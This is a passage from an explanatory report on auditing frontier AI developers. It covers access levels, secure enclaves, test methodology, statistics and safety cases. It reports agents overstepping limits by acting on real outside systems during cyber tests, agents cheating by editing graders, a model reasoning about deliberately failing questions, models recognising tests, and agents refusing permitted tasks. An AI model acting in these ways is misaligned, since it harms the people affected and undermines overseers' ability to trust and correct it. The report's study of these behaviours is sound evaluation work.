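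Access can vary greatly even between one auditor's reviews of the same document. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had assessed another section of Anthropic's Risk Report for METR using only the company's internal version, in a review they call relatively lightweight (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

The November assessment has some features of AAL-2, above all access to extensive non-public data. But it covered only one risk, while AAL-2 calls for a broader look at the company over several months. AAL-2 therefore seems to be arriving somewhat later than Brundage and colleagues estimated. An AAL-3 audit takes several years, so none that began after they proposed the scale could be complete yet.

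### Four errors of scope

Brundage and colleagues distinguish four forms of abstraction error, the mistake of judging a whole company from one part.

The first, called portfolio blindness, is to audit only the most visible or best-behaved system. A frontier developer also has research models, previews for partners, versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product.

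Even if auditors pick the right system, configuration drift can make their conclusion wrong later, for instance if the company loosens a filter. The conclusion can also be wrong from the first day if they tested a trial set-up that differed from the one in use.

A system built from safe parts can also be unsafe. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat may still help carry it out when other software has it work through a long series of smaller steps. Conversely, strong controls can keep a system's risk low even if its model has worrying abilities.

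Finally, a company that protects its product well may still protect its model weights badly. Logins and usage limits don't stop a thief who copies the weights from a training system and runs them elsewhere. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have stolen intellectual property related to AI research from at least two frontier companies.

Events at Anthropic show how portfolio blindness could arise. In May 2025 the company first deployed models with classifiers, filters that block help with biological weapons. If an auditor had tested the public product that autumn with thousands of dangerous requests and seen the classifiers stop nearly all of them, the auditor could have accurately reported that the product's protection worked.

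Until April 2026, however, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms Anthropic used to collect human feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges, or some 2,700 each, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which takes the figures from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The figures don't show that anyone sought or received help with a weapon. But a reader who took the audit as a verdict on the company's protection against biological misuse would have been badly misled.

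The auditor could have found the gap by listing every route by which people could reach the models, then comparing the traffic on each with the classifiers' logs. A route with millions of exchanges and no classifier records would have stood out. Sending more requests to the public product would not have helped. At AAL-1, the auditor would probably have accepted the company's own list of routes. At AAL-2, the auditor would have found the gap if the sample happened to include the feedback platforms. Only AAL-3 would have given the auditor the authority to check everything.

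### On-site work, monitored devices and clean teams

Auditors can examine a company's secrets without keeping a copy. They can work in the company's offices on devices it supplies and monitors, using accounts that open only the files each person needs and expire when the audit ends. The company can protect paper documents with reading rooms and escorts. It can also build an interface that lets auditors run some grey-box and white-box tests on the model while the weights stay on its servers, and keep a log of what the auditors do.

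The practice of using a clean team comes from mergers. When a company considers buying a rival, a small group may study the rival's confidential information while staying out of any decision where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. In an AI audit, a clean team of two or three people might read the training records under a strict non-disclosure agreement and tell their colleagues only whether the records support the company's claims. This limits leaks, but the rest of the audit team has to rely on a conclusion it can't check.

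EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment, and that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on redacted material.

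That is better than the terms of the lighter October review, which Anthropic could have vetoed, though Anthropic made no redactions to it. Still, outsiders reading the November assessment can't follow the evidence on the points that mattered most, so they have to trust METR's judgement. Under AAL-3, an oversight body would receive the unredacted report and could inspect the audit.

### Secure enclaves

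Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because questions that a developer sees may end up in the training data of its next model, and high scores will then mean little. Normally, either the auditor has to risk sending the questions to the developer, or the developer has to risk handing over the model's weights.

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer in which the chip encrypts everything in memory, so that even the data centre's operator can't read it. The chip also issues a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. The developer and the auditor each check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on before sending in the weights and the questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

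*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a small trial of this in 2024 by Anthropic, UK AISI and OpenMined, the non-profit that develops the open-source software PySyft. A researcher wrote the test using fake stand-ins for the model and data, both organisations reviewed and approved the code, and the enclave then ran it on GPT-2 and five rows from a public set of biology questions. GPT-2, an old public model, took the place of an Anthropic model.

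OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluation process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, so people spent nearly all the time agreeing on a tiny job. The trial also left the model's architecture visible to the researcher, and the team warned that in a large cluster, the timing of messages between chips might leak further secrets. OpenMined acknowledges that the trial did not protect any organisation's actual confidential assets.

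Google took that step in August 2026. AVERI, a non-profit that Miles Brundage founded to promote frontier auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unused questions from a private safety benchmark, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own test. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, by the Google team (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), says that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions.

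The guarantee was incomplete. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), a report by the participants, explains that some of Google's code was proprietary and went uninspected, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google's services also signed and verified the enclave's fingerprint. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude, but here the cloud provider was the company AVERI wanted to hide its questions from. The test ran on a single graphics chip, and the largest models need many. NIST is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations.

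Enclaves are most useful for repeated tests with secret questions, since both sides can approve the code once and reuse it. They can't replace interviews or searches of decision records, so they solve only part of the access problem at AAL-2 and above.

### Why companies restrict access

Companies have good reasons to be careful about giving auditors access. Weights are expensive to produce, and anyone who steals them can remove the safeguards, so each additional person or machine with access increases the risk of theft. Charnock and colleagues note that even log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and details of its architecture. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Auditors who work for several developers might also unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another. Supervising auditors takes staff time and can delay a release.

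Charnock and colleagues reply that safeguards from other industries can probably contain these risks. Brundage and colleagues add that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, penetration testers and potential buyers. One developer, Anthropic, reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that government testers did more effective red-teaming when it gave them deeper access.

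The reply is strongest for weights, because auditors can test a model thoroughly without holding a copy. It is weaker for knowledge, because someone who has learned how a developer trains its best model can't unlearn it before visiting a competitor, and a non-disclosure agreement is hard to enforce against a hint in conversation. Limiting the most valuable details to a few people, and making them wait before they work for a rival, would reduce this risk but worsen the shortage of auditors.

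Charnock and colleagues also suggest that the benefits of access may outweigh the drawbacks for companies, since they often volunteer for outside assessments. But companies that volunteer choose their own terms and can withdraw. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although the two had worked together before. Brundage and colleagues propose that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do when a client withholds records. That would penalise a company for refusing access during an audit, but it would not help an evaluator the company never lets in.

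## How a model is tested, step by step

Auditors who have access to a model get most of their evidence about what it can do from tests. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes one test in enough detail to follow. The team, which included staff from UK AISI, its American counterpart and METR, tested how good AI models were at hacking. They ran the test in Inspect, the open-source software that UK AISI created for evaluating language models.

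An evaluation in UK AISI's *Inspect* has three main parts. A dataset holds the tasks, with the correct answers or guidance for grading. A solver puts each task to the model, either as a single prompt or by running the model as an agent, which uses tools and chooses its own next steps. A scorer grades the result. In a simple example from the documentation, the model reads short stories about people who walk in and out of rooms and move things around, then answers questions such as where Hannah will look for her sweater. The correct answer to that question is "pantry". Because the model's answers are likely to be wordy, the example uses a language model to score them.

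### From a feared harm to tasks

Cyber tests address the fear that a model will help people break into computer systems, but that harm is too vague to test as stated. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they choose any tasks. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the EU. A workable definition for a cyber test might be a model's ability to find and exploit a flaw in an unfamiliar system, working alone from a command line.

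People who know the field must then write or choose tasks that match the definition. Dubois and colleagues used Cybench, a public set of 40 professional-level tasks from four security competitions. In each task, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag, which it can normally reach only by solving the security problem. Reusing existing tests saves a lot of work, and Inspect includes more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

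Flags are popular partly because a computer can check them instantly. The International Network warns that automation leads evaluators to favour what a machine can score over what they want to know. Cybench, for example, measures whether an agent can solve puzzles designed to be solvable, which is weak evidence of whether it could stay unnoticed in a company's network for a month.

Testers also need to compare a model's score with how people do, since 10% might be poor or alarming depending on the human result. Inspect lets human experts attempt the same tasks in the same environment. This is expensive because a hard task can take a skilled person many hours.

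### The isolated environment

Agents run code, and in a cyber test some of that code is meant to attack computer systems. Engineers therefore build a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the agent away from other systems. Dubois and colleagues used a container, which is a sealed-off software environment inside a computer. It included a command line, Python and Kali Linux, an operating system made for security work. Inspect supports several kinds of sandbox, so evaluators don't have to write their own.

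The more tightly engineers seal the sandbox, the less the test resembles a real attack, because real attackers can use the internet. For this reason, UK AISI gave agents internet access in some of its cyber tests. In a small number of runs, the agents used it to act against real systems and people outside their task. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents ran on Anthropic and OpenAI models.

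UK AISI disclosed the incident in August 2026 and paused its riskiest cyber tests. Eight weeks later it could resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. Several of its teams worked on these changes with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A small audit firm would struggle to find that much help, and might have to give up the most realistic tests.

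### Eliciting the best performance

If evaluators give a capable model a bad prompt or the wrong tools, it will look harmless. Elicitation is the work of preventing this. Research engineers rewrite instructions, add tools, change how long the model reasons before it acts, and measure how the score changes. They can have another AI model rewrite the prompts, but somebody still has to decide what to try. In the Cybench test, each agent could run code, reason at length and use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, with no limit on time or on the number of actions.

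These choices can change the result a great deal. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which adding a missing tool improved performance by more than 10%. It also cites evidence that agents' success on cyber tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase in the budget adds about the same number of points, and there is no obvious budget at which to stop testing. An auditor who reports that a model failed should say how much the attempt cost, because a hostile government could spend more.

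Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. If engineers try 50 prompts and report the best score, some of that score is luck. The International Network calls tuning on the questions used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests splitting the tasks into three groups: two to five for a first look, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% kept unseen until the end. These percentages are a rule of thumb and work badly for small tests such as Cybench, which would have only eight to twelve tasks left for the final score.

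Evaluators must also check that they are testing the model they intend to. The company hosting it may run a compressed version to save money, or run it with a software fault, and the average score alone may not show this. A small trial run lets evaluators compare their results with published ones and investigate any large gap before they spend the rest of the budget.

### Repeated trials

A model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Some of this variation remains even at "temperature zero", the setting that removes deliberate randomness, partly because of how the host company groups requests. Dubois and colleagues therefore ran each of the 40 tasks ten times, for a total of 400 attempts. The evaluator sets the number of repetitions and the limits on tokens, time and cost, and the Inspect software automatically runs the attempts and saves a log of each.

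The right way to combine the attempts depends on the harm, so two accurate reports about the same model can give very different impressions. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of breaking into a system each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who can keep trying has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, chance of succeeding at least once in ten. A customer, however, wants the agent to succeed every time, and an agent that handles 90% of requests correctly will get five in a row right only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

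### AI models as graders and testers

A program can check a flag, but it can't judge whether a page of chemistry advice would help someone make a weapon. To grade answers like that, experts write a rubric describing what each grade requires, and an AI model applies it to thousands of answers. Dubois and colleagues list several ways this goes wrong. AI graders can give higher scores to longer answers, and some do the same for their own output or that of similar models. Occasionally a grader starts doing the task itself instead of grading the answer.

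The main way to check an AI grader is to have people grade a representative sample without seeing the AI's grades, then compare the two sets. Evaluators can also use several AI graders and examine cases where they disagree, or require the grader to cite the passage that justifies its decision. They need to repeat the human comparison if they change the grading model.

Small grading errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are dangerous, and the grader catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it will flag 90 dangerous and 495 harmless ones, and the apparent failure rate will be 5.85%. Evaluators who know the grader's error rates can correct for this:

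(5.85% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 1%

But if the true false-alarm rate is 5.5% and they believe it is 5%, they will report 1% when the right answer is about 0.4%. It would be safer for people to read all 585 flagged answers and a sample of the others to estimate how many dangerous ones the grader missed.

AI models can also act as testers, by playing a customer or writing thousands of variations on a harmful request. These testers make mistakes too, and the mistakes count against the model being tested. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs from an airline customer-service benchmark with simulated customers. They concluded that task errors and ambiguities had led the benchmark to understate leading agents' performance by nearly 50% when the agents had to succeed five times in a row.

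### Reading the transcripts

The scores in the Cybench test were lower than Dubois and colleagues expected, so they read some of the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what each agent had done. Some agents had refused key steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway, so the low scores partly reflected unwillingness to do the tasks. A report based on the scores alone could have misled the public into thinking the models were worse at hacking than they were.

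To find out how common refusals were, the team first searched the transcripts for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous". This missed many refusals because the models phrased them in too many ways. The team then had an AI model read whole transcripts and sort them into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, persistent refusal, and indirect refusal, where the agent avoids the task without saying so. A researcher labelled 400 transcripts by hand, and the AI chose the same category for 99% of them.

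This result is encouraging, but a refusal is fairly easy to recognise, and one person supplied all the labels. The team also broadened its definition of indirect refusal after looking at the comparison, then rechecked it on the same transcripts, which is a mild form of the mistake that split datasets are meant to prevent. Dubois and colleagues say that how best to detect more abstract behaviour, such as awareness of being tested, is still an open question.

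Refusals are one kind of false failure. Kirgis and colleagues found others in published evaluations. On some benchmarks, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks. Overly strict grading led one test to underestimate Anthropic's Opus 4.5 by 17%, and a scoring bug led another to underestimate its Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. In a safety audit, underestimating a model's capabilities is more dangerous than overestimating them.

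Agents can also pass tests by cheating. They have found the answers to security puzzles on blogs, copied the fix for a software bug from the project's later history, and edited the code that graded them. Hamin and Edelman explain in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that the American testing centre built an AI tool to search its old transcripts for such cases. Evaluators who find one can change the score, close the loophole and run the task again.

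Transcripts also show how an agent failed. A coding agent that makes a typing error and one that deletes a whole branch of a company's code both score zero, but the second is less safe to use.

A single evaluation can produce hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning, according to IFP, an American think tank. Staff cannot read all of it. Dubois and colleagues suggest starting with the suspicious runs: successes that took very few steps, attempts that ran into a limit, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.

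### What a clean result proves

Suppose evaluators send a model 10,000 independent requests and it handles every one safely. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a model completes 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.03%. A service that handles 100 million requests a day could still fail 30,000 times a day without contradicting the test, though the true number could also be zero. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 300 million trials without a failure. A single failure in the original 10,000 would raise the bound to about 47,000 a day.

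The formula assumes that every trial gives new information. Repeated attempts at the same task give less, because a model that has solved a task nine times will probably solve it the tenth time. Statisticians measure this with the within-task correlation, ρ. It is 0 if attempts at the same task are no more alike than attempts at different tasks, and 1 if every attempt at a task ends the same way. When evaluators try each task m times and make N attempts in total, the effective sample size is:

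N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If a model tries 200 tasks ten times each, and results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 runs count as 2,000 / 5.5, or about 364 independent runs. If the model succeeds half the time, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points, whereas ignoring the correlation would give 2. If none of the 2,000 runs failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be roughly 0.8% instead of 0.15%. Under the same assumption, the 400 attempts at Cybench would count as about 73.

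Running the same tasks more often hardly increases the effective sample. With 100 attempts at each of the 200 tasks, the evaluators would do 20,000 runs for an effective sample of 396, and no number of repetitions could raise it above 400. If they kept to 2,000 runs but spread them over 400 tasks, the effective sample would be 667. Computing power is relatively easy to buy, but good new tasks require people with the right expertise, who are scarce.

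Whether this matters depends on what the auditor is claiming. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Repetition is useful for measuring the first, and the penalty above doesn't apply to it. An auditor nearly always wants the second, because the concern is whether the model can solve puzzles of this kind, not just the 200 in the test.

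NIST tested a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question separately from each AI model's ability, using results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks. It often gave narrower margins of error than simple averaging, but it requires more assumptions. It also showed differences that don't appear in averages. The AI models scored about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems, but on the table problems their results varied less between attempts at the same question and more between questions. An evaluator therefore learns less from repeating a table question than from repeating a logic question.

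Neither calculation covers users who search for weaknesses. Both rely on the test requests being a random sample of what users will send, and attackers don't send random requests. If one phrase in a billion defeats a safeguard, random testing will almost certainly miss it. But someone who spends a week looking for it may find it, and can then defeat the safeguard every time and post the phrase online.

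After experiments on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, NIST similarly concluded that evaluations have to adapt, because red-teaming can uncover new weaknesses in systems that already resist known attacks. For this kind of threat, a report should include how skilled the attackers were and how long they took to succeed, because these details are more informative than a percentage.

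### Reporting the result

The evaluators' report should let others repeat the test. The International Network recommends recording the version of the model, the company hosting it, the prompts and settings, and whether safeguards were on. It also recommends keeping full logs of both the model and the AI grader. It considers it best practice for evaluators to agree on the experiments, and even on a draft of the report, before they start testing, because this makes it harder to change what the test is meant to measure after seeing the results.

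A careful conclusion is limited to what was tested, for example that a named version of a model, with certain tools and a budget of 2.5 million tokens, solved between 35% and 57% of a defined set of tasks. How much danger that represents is a separate judgement, which needs evidence about attackers and defences as well as the model.

### Tests that many auditors can share

Auditors would duplicate most of this work if each built everything alone. Inspect already saves them much of the programming, and shared guidance settles some of the arguments about method. In January 2026 the American testing centre published a draft of such guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft, which covers choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary and applies only to benchmarks that a computer can run and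 score. The International Network based its own guide partly on this draft.

The tests themselves are harder to share, because publishing the questions would spoil them. One solution is a secret test set that a trusted body keeps and runs for everyone. NIST launched such a platform, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. NIST (2026) explains that one group of participants supplies unpublished data and a task, and another submits models. NIST runs the models on the data and publishes the scores by name, with their uncertainty. For example, an owner of sensitive medical data could find out which model handles it best without giving the data to any AI company.

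AITE is still very small. It opened with three tests and results from one model. The tests cover image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so they are of little use for a safety audit of a frontier developer. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests and full automation, but its four-phase plan has no dates. Companies choose whether to submit their models, so one that expects an embarrassing score can opt out.

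DualChem, released in October 2026, is closer to what frontier auditors need. Scale AI, a company that builds tests and data for AI, developed it with the government's testing centre, which chose chemistry as the subject. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it has 600 questions that experts selected and people with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed. Earlier chemistry tests used openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem asks realistic questions, such as how to make a substance, where the same method could serve good or bad purposes.

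Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. They typically got about half of the questions right, and the best got about 67%. More worryingly, models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use, and they weren't more inclined to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

Scale describes the test as a measure of how far a model could help a novice. The questions don't measure this directly, since no novices took part. A model may know the right procedure but explain it too badly for a beginner to follow, or it may get a question wrong and still save somebody weeks of reading. To measure the help itself, researchers would have to give one group of people the model and another only a search engine, then compare what each group can do. Such studies are slow, so DualChem is probably most useful for deciding which models need one.

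Keeping questions secret also makes errors in them harder to find. Kirgis and colleagues could find many of the faults in popular benchmarks because anyone could read the logs. An error in a secret test can go unnoticed for years, and if every auditor in the country uses that test, they will all make the same mistake. The test's owner could reduce this risk by letting a few outside experts inspect the questions and by retiring and publishing some of them each year.

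### Testing a hiring tool

Much of this process is unnecessary for ordinary products, the second workload of a national scheme. Someone auditing a tool that screens job applicants doesn't need a sealed environment or a helpful-only model. Elicitation would be a mistake, because the auditor wants to know how the tool treats people with the employer's own settings, including any bad ones.

The tool can reject people who could do the job or let through people who couldn't. The International Network notes that employers differ on which error they care about more. An auditor looking for discrimination asks whether the errors fall more heavily on some groups. Suppose the tool assessed 1,000 qualified men and 1,000 qualified women, and wrongly rejected 25% of the men and 30% of the women. The gap is 5 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 4, so it is probably real. With 100 people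 in each group, the margin would be about 12 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance. Small employers will often have samples this small, as will auditors examining small groups such as older women from one ethnic minority.

It is hard to know which applicants were qualified, because an employer never finds out how the people it rejected would have performed. The auditor can ask experienced recruiters to assess a sample of applications without seeing the tool's decisions, but the recruiters may have the same biases as the tool. New York City's audits avoid the problem by comparing how often the tool selects each group, although a difference in selection rates doesn't show whether the tool made mistakes. Paired applications, identical except for the applicant's sex, can show whether a tool reacts directly to sex, but not whether it marks people down for career breaks, which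 more women than men take.

NIST has been working on tests of whole products. In its ARIA pilot programme, organisations submitted complete applications for testing in set scenarios (NIST, 2025). The scores combined experts' assessments with the reactions of people who had tried the applications, according to GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft published in August 2026, sets out a method for designing assessments around the effects a system has in use. Each organisation can build an assessment to suit its own goals, so the method is flexible enough for both hospitals and banks. However, two lenders who follow it could get results that can't be compared.

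### Where testing is getting harder

Once the best models answer almost everything correctly, a benchmark can no longer separate them. On 200 questions, a score of 98% is just two answers better than 97%. A worse problem for safety audits is that the benchmark stops providing evidence that a model is safe. A model that fails an easy test of dangerous knowledge, after proper elicitation, is probably not dangerous in that respect. When models start to pass, the test can't give that reassurance, and it can't measure how far their knowledge exceeds what it covers. The top score on DualChem is 67%, which leaves some room for improvement, though perhaps not for long.

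High scores can also overstate how useful a model is. SWE-Bench is a well-known test in which models repair real software. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that the people who maintain that software would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed.

Models can also recognise that they are being tested, which may be due to a flaw in the test. Users of AgentHarm, a benchmark for harmful behaviour by agents, discovered only later that its error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark". A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, or do worse on purpose. In one transcript cited by Kirgis and colleagues, an OpenAI model reasoned that it should answer some physics questions incorrectly to avoid a penalty for doing too well.

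Evaluators can remove obvious clues that a model is being tested and search transcripts for remarks about it. But the International Network warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and there is no established way yet to measure how often this happens. It is safest for auditors to report any remarks they find, and to treat good behaviour in a test as weaker evidence of safety than inability to do a dangerous task. Failure at the task is good evidence only if the model was trying, which is one reason auditors ask for permission to train the model further on it.

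Much of this checking also depends on reading the model's reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that let people oversee frontier models during UK AISI's pre-release tests, and found that many were weakening, some faster than expected. If models put less of their reasoning into words, transcripts will still show what an agent did, but auditors will find it harder to tell an honest failure from a deliberate one. They will need more of the white-box access that companies are most reluctant to give.

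## How test results become a risk judgement that stays current

If a model solves half of a set of hacking tasks, the auditor learns something about its ability but much less about the risk. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and both depend on facts that no test of the model measures, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well their targets are defended.

Readers also tend to read too much into capability scores. METR's "time horizon" rates a model by how long the hardest tasks it can manage would take a skilled person. One of the measure's main developers, writing for METR (2026), warns that people overstate its precision and misread it as the time an AI can work independently. A model with a ten-hour horizon can do some jobs that would take a person ten hours, but it may finish them in minutes and may fail at other jobs of the same length.

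Developers and auditors get from ability to risk in three main ways: capability thresholds, safety cases and quantitative risk models.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a developer commits to certain safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It therefore kept the existing biological safeguards on Fable, the version for general use, and gave only vetted users direct access to Mythos.

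A company that sets a threshold decides what it will do before it knows the test result, when it has less reason to make excuses. It also doesn't need to estimate how many people want to build a weapon. But without that estimate, a threshold can't show whether the safeguards are enough.

To show that a model is below a threshold, evaluators need a test hard enough for the model to fail. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on past trends and a little information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.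 It also drew on background about trends and earlier models. As tests become too easy, outside judgements about thresholds depend more on what the developer chooses to share.

Companies can also change their thresholds. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Such changes can be justified, since an old definition may describe a danger badly. An auditor can guard against changes made for convenience by applying both the old and new wording and reporting any difference in the result.

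Crossing a threshold also doesn't settle whether to release a model. OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model in August 2026 after the model crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). *AI #181* noted that Astra was still on track for a wide release. Somebody had to judge whether the precautions were sufficient, and the threshold didn't include a method for making that judgement.

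### Safety cases

A safety case sets out the reasons for such a judgement. Its author starts with a main claim, for instance that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence that somebody can check. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is an early example, written as practice for possible later obligations. It concludes that there is a very low but not fully negligible risk that misaligned models, which act on aims their developer did not intend, contribute to a catastrophe.

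The section on misalignment in Anthropic's August 2026 report has eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that the company knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that is unknown to the company and pervades the model's behaviour is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low.
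5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from unknown pervasive misalignment.
7. The company has considered enough of the ways a catastrophe could happen.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low.

This layout lets an auditor see where the argument is weak. Because Anthropic has only modest confidence in claim 6, the case against a hidden, pervasive fault depends heavily on claims 1 and 3. Claim 7 is especially hard to check, because much of the evidence for it is that nobody has thought of another danger. Readers also can't calculate how "unlikely" and "somewhat likely" combine, so two careful readers may combine them differently.

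Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of auditing such claims. She says there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies' training may simply have taught models to do well on the alignment benchmarks. She also complains that companies don't make structured, standardised claims that outsiders could verify. Anthropic's eight claims partly address this last complaint, but a well-organised argument can still depend on measurements that nobody knows how to make.

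### Multiplying probabilities along a path to harm

A quantitative risk model replaces the words with numbers. Suppose a government wants to know how many serious cyberattacks a model would cause each year that would not otherwise happen. An analyst might divide the path to harm into four steps, with these invented figures:

- 20 criminal groups a year try to use the model for an attack.
- 10% of them get past its safeguards.
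- 5% of those then break into a target that they could not have broken into without the model.
- 50% of the break-ins cause serious damage before the defenders stop them.

20 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.05 attacks a year

That is one attack every 20 years. If each costs $200 million, the expected loss is $10 million a year.

Model tests inform only the middle two inputs. Red-teaming gives some idea of how often attackers get past the safeguards, and hacking tests give a rougher idea of how much the model would help them. Police or intelligence agencies must supply the number of groups, and people who defend networks must supply the last input.

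Suppose somebody posts online a reliable way around the safeguards, so that the 10% becomes 100%. The risk model then predicts 0.5 attacks a year and an expected loss of $100 million. If the safeguards are instead ten times better than the analyst thought, the prediction falls to 0.005 attacks and $1 million. The chance of at least one attack in a year is 1 − e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of attacks. This is about 0.5% in the best case, 5% in the original estimate and 39% in the worst case. A government willing to accept a 2% chance couldn't tell from these results whether to allow the AI model.

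Usually several inputs are uncertain. If three of them each have a plausible range spanning a factor of ten, the highest possible answer is 1,000 times the lowest. All three are unlikely to be at their extremes together, though. If their errors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the plausible range for the answer spans a factor of about 10^√3, or 54. Each percentage must also apply to the groups that got through the previous step. Groups that can defeat safeguards are probably more skilled than average, so they are more likely to complete an attack but less likely to need the model's help.

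Even a very uncertain calculation can be useful for deciding what to investigate next. In the example, a month of red-teaming would probably improve the estimate more than another hacking benchmark would. The method works best for risks with records of past losses, such as fraud and ordinary cybercrime. It is much weaker for the risk that people lose control of an AI system, because there is little history to estimate the inputs from. Cotra thinks this risk is hard to bound with confidence even over a few months.

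### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claim

In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues published METR's review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. They examined the claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low. Anthropic had previously called this risk "very low". Anthropic explained in its September system card that it had changed the rating because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

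The reviewers saw only the internal version of the report, so they could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, but not whether the evidence was accurate or complete.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models' capabilities were limited. They put much less weight on the safety case's claims that training had made the models behave well and that the company's safeguards would catch misbehaviour.

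METR could not confidently rule out that the models were misaligned, and it called the report "far from adequate" for that purpose. It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This second criticism is more serious, because a method that would report low risk even if the risk were higher provides no evidence that the risk is low. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

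Anthropic commented on the review before publication. METR made minor changes to the wording and method in response, but did not change its conclusions.

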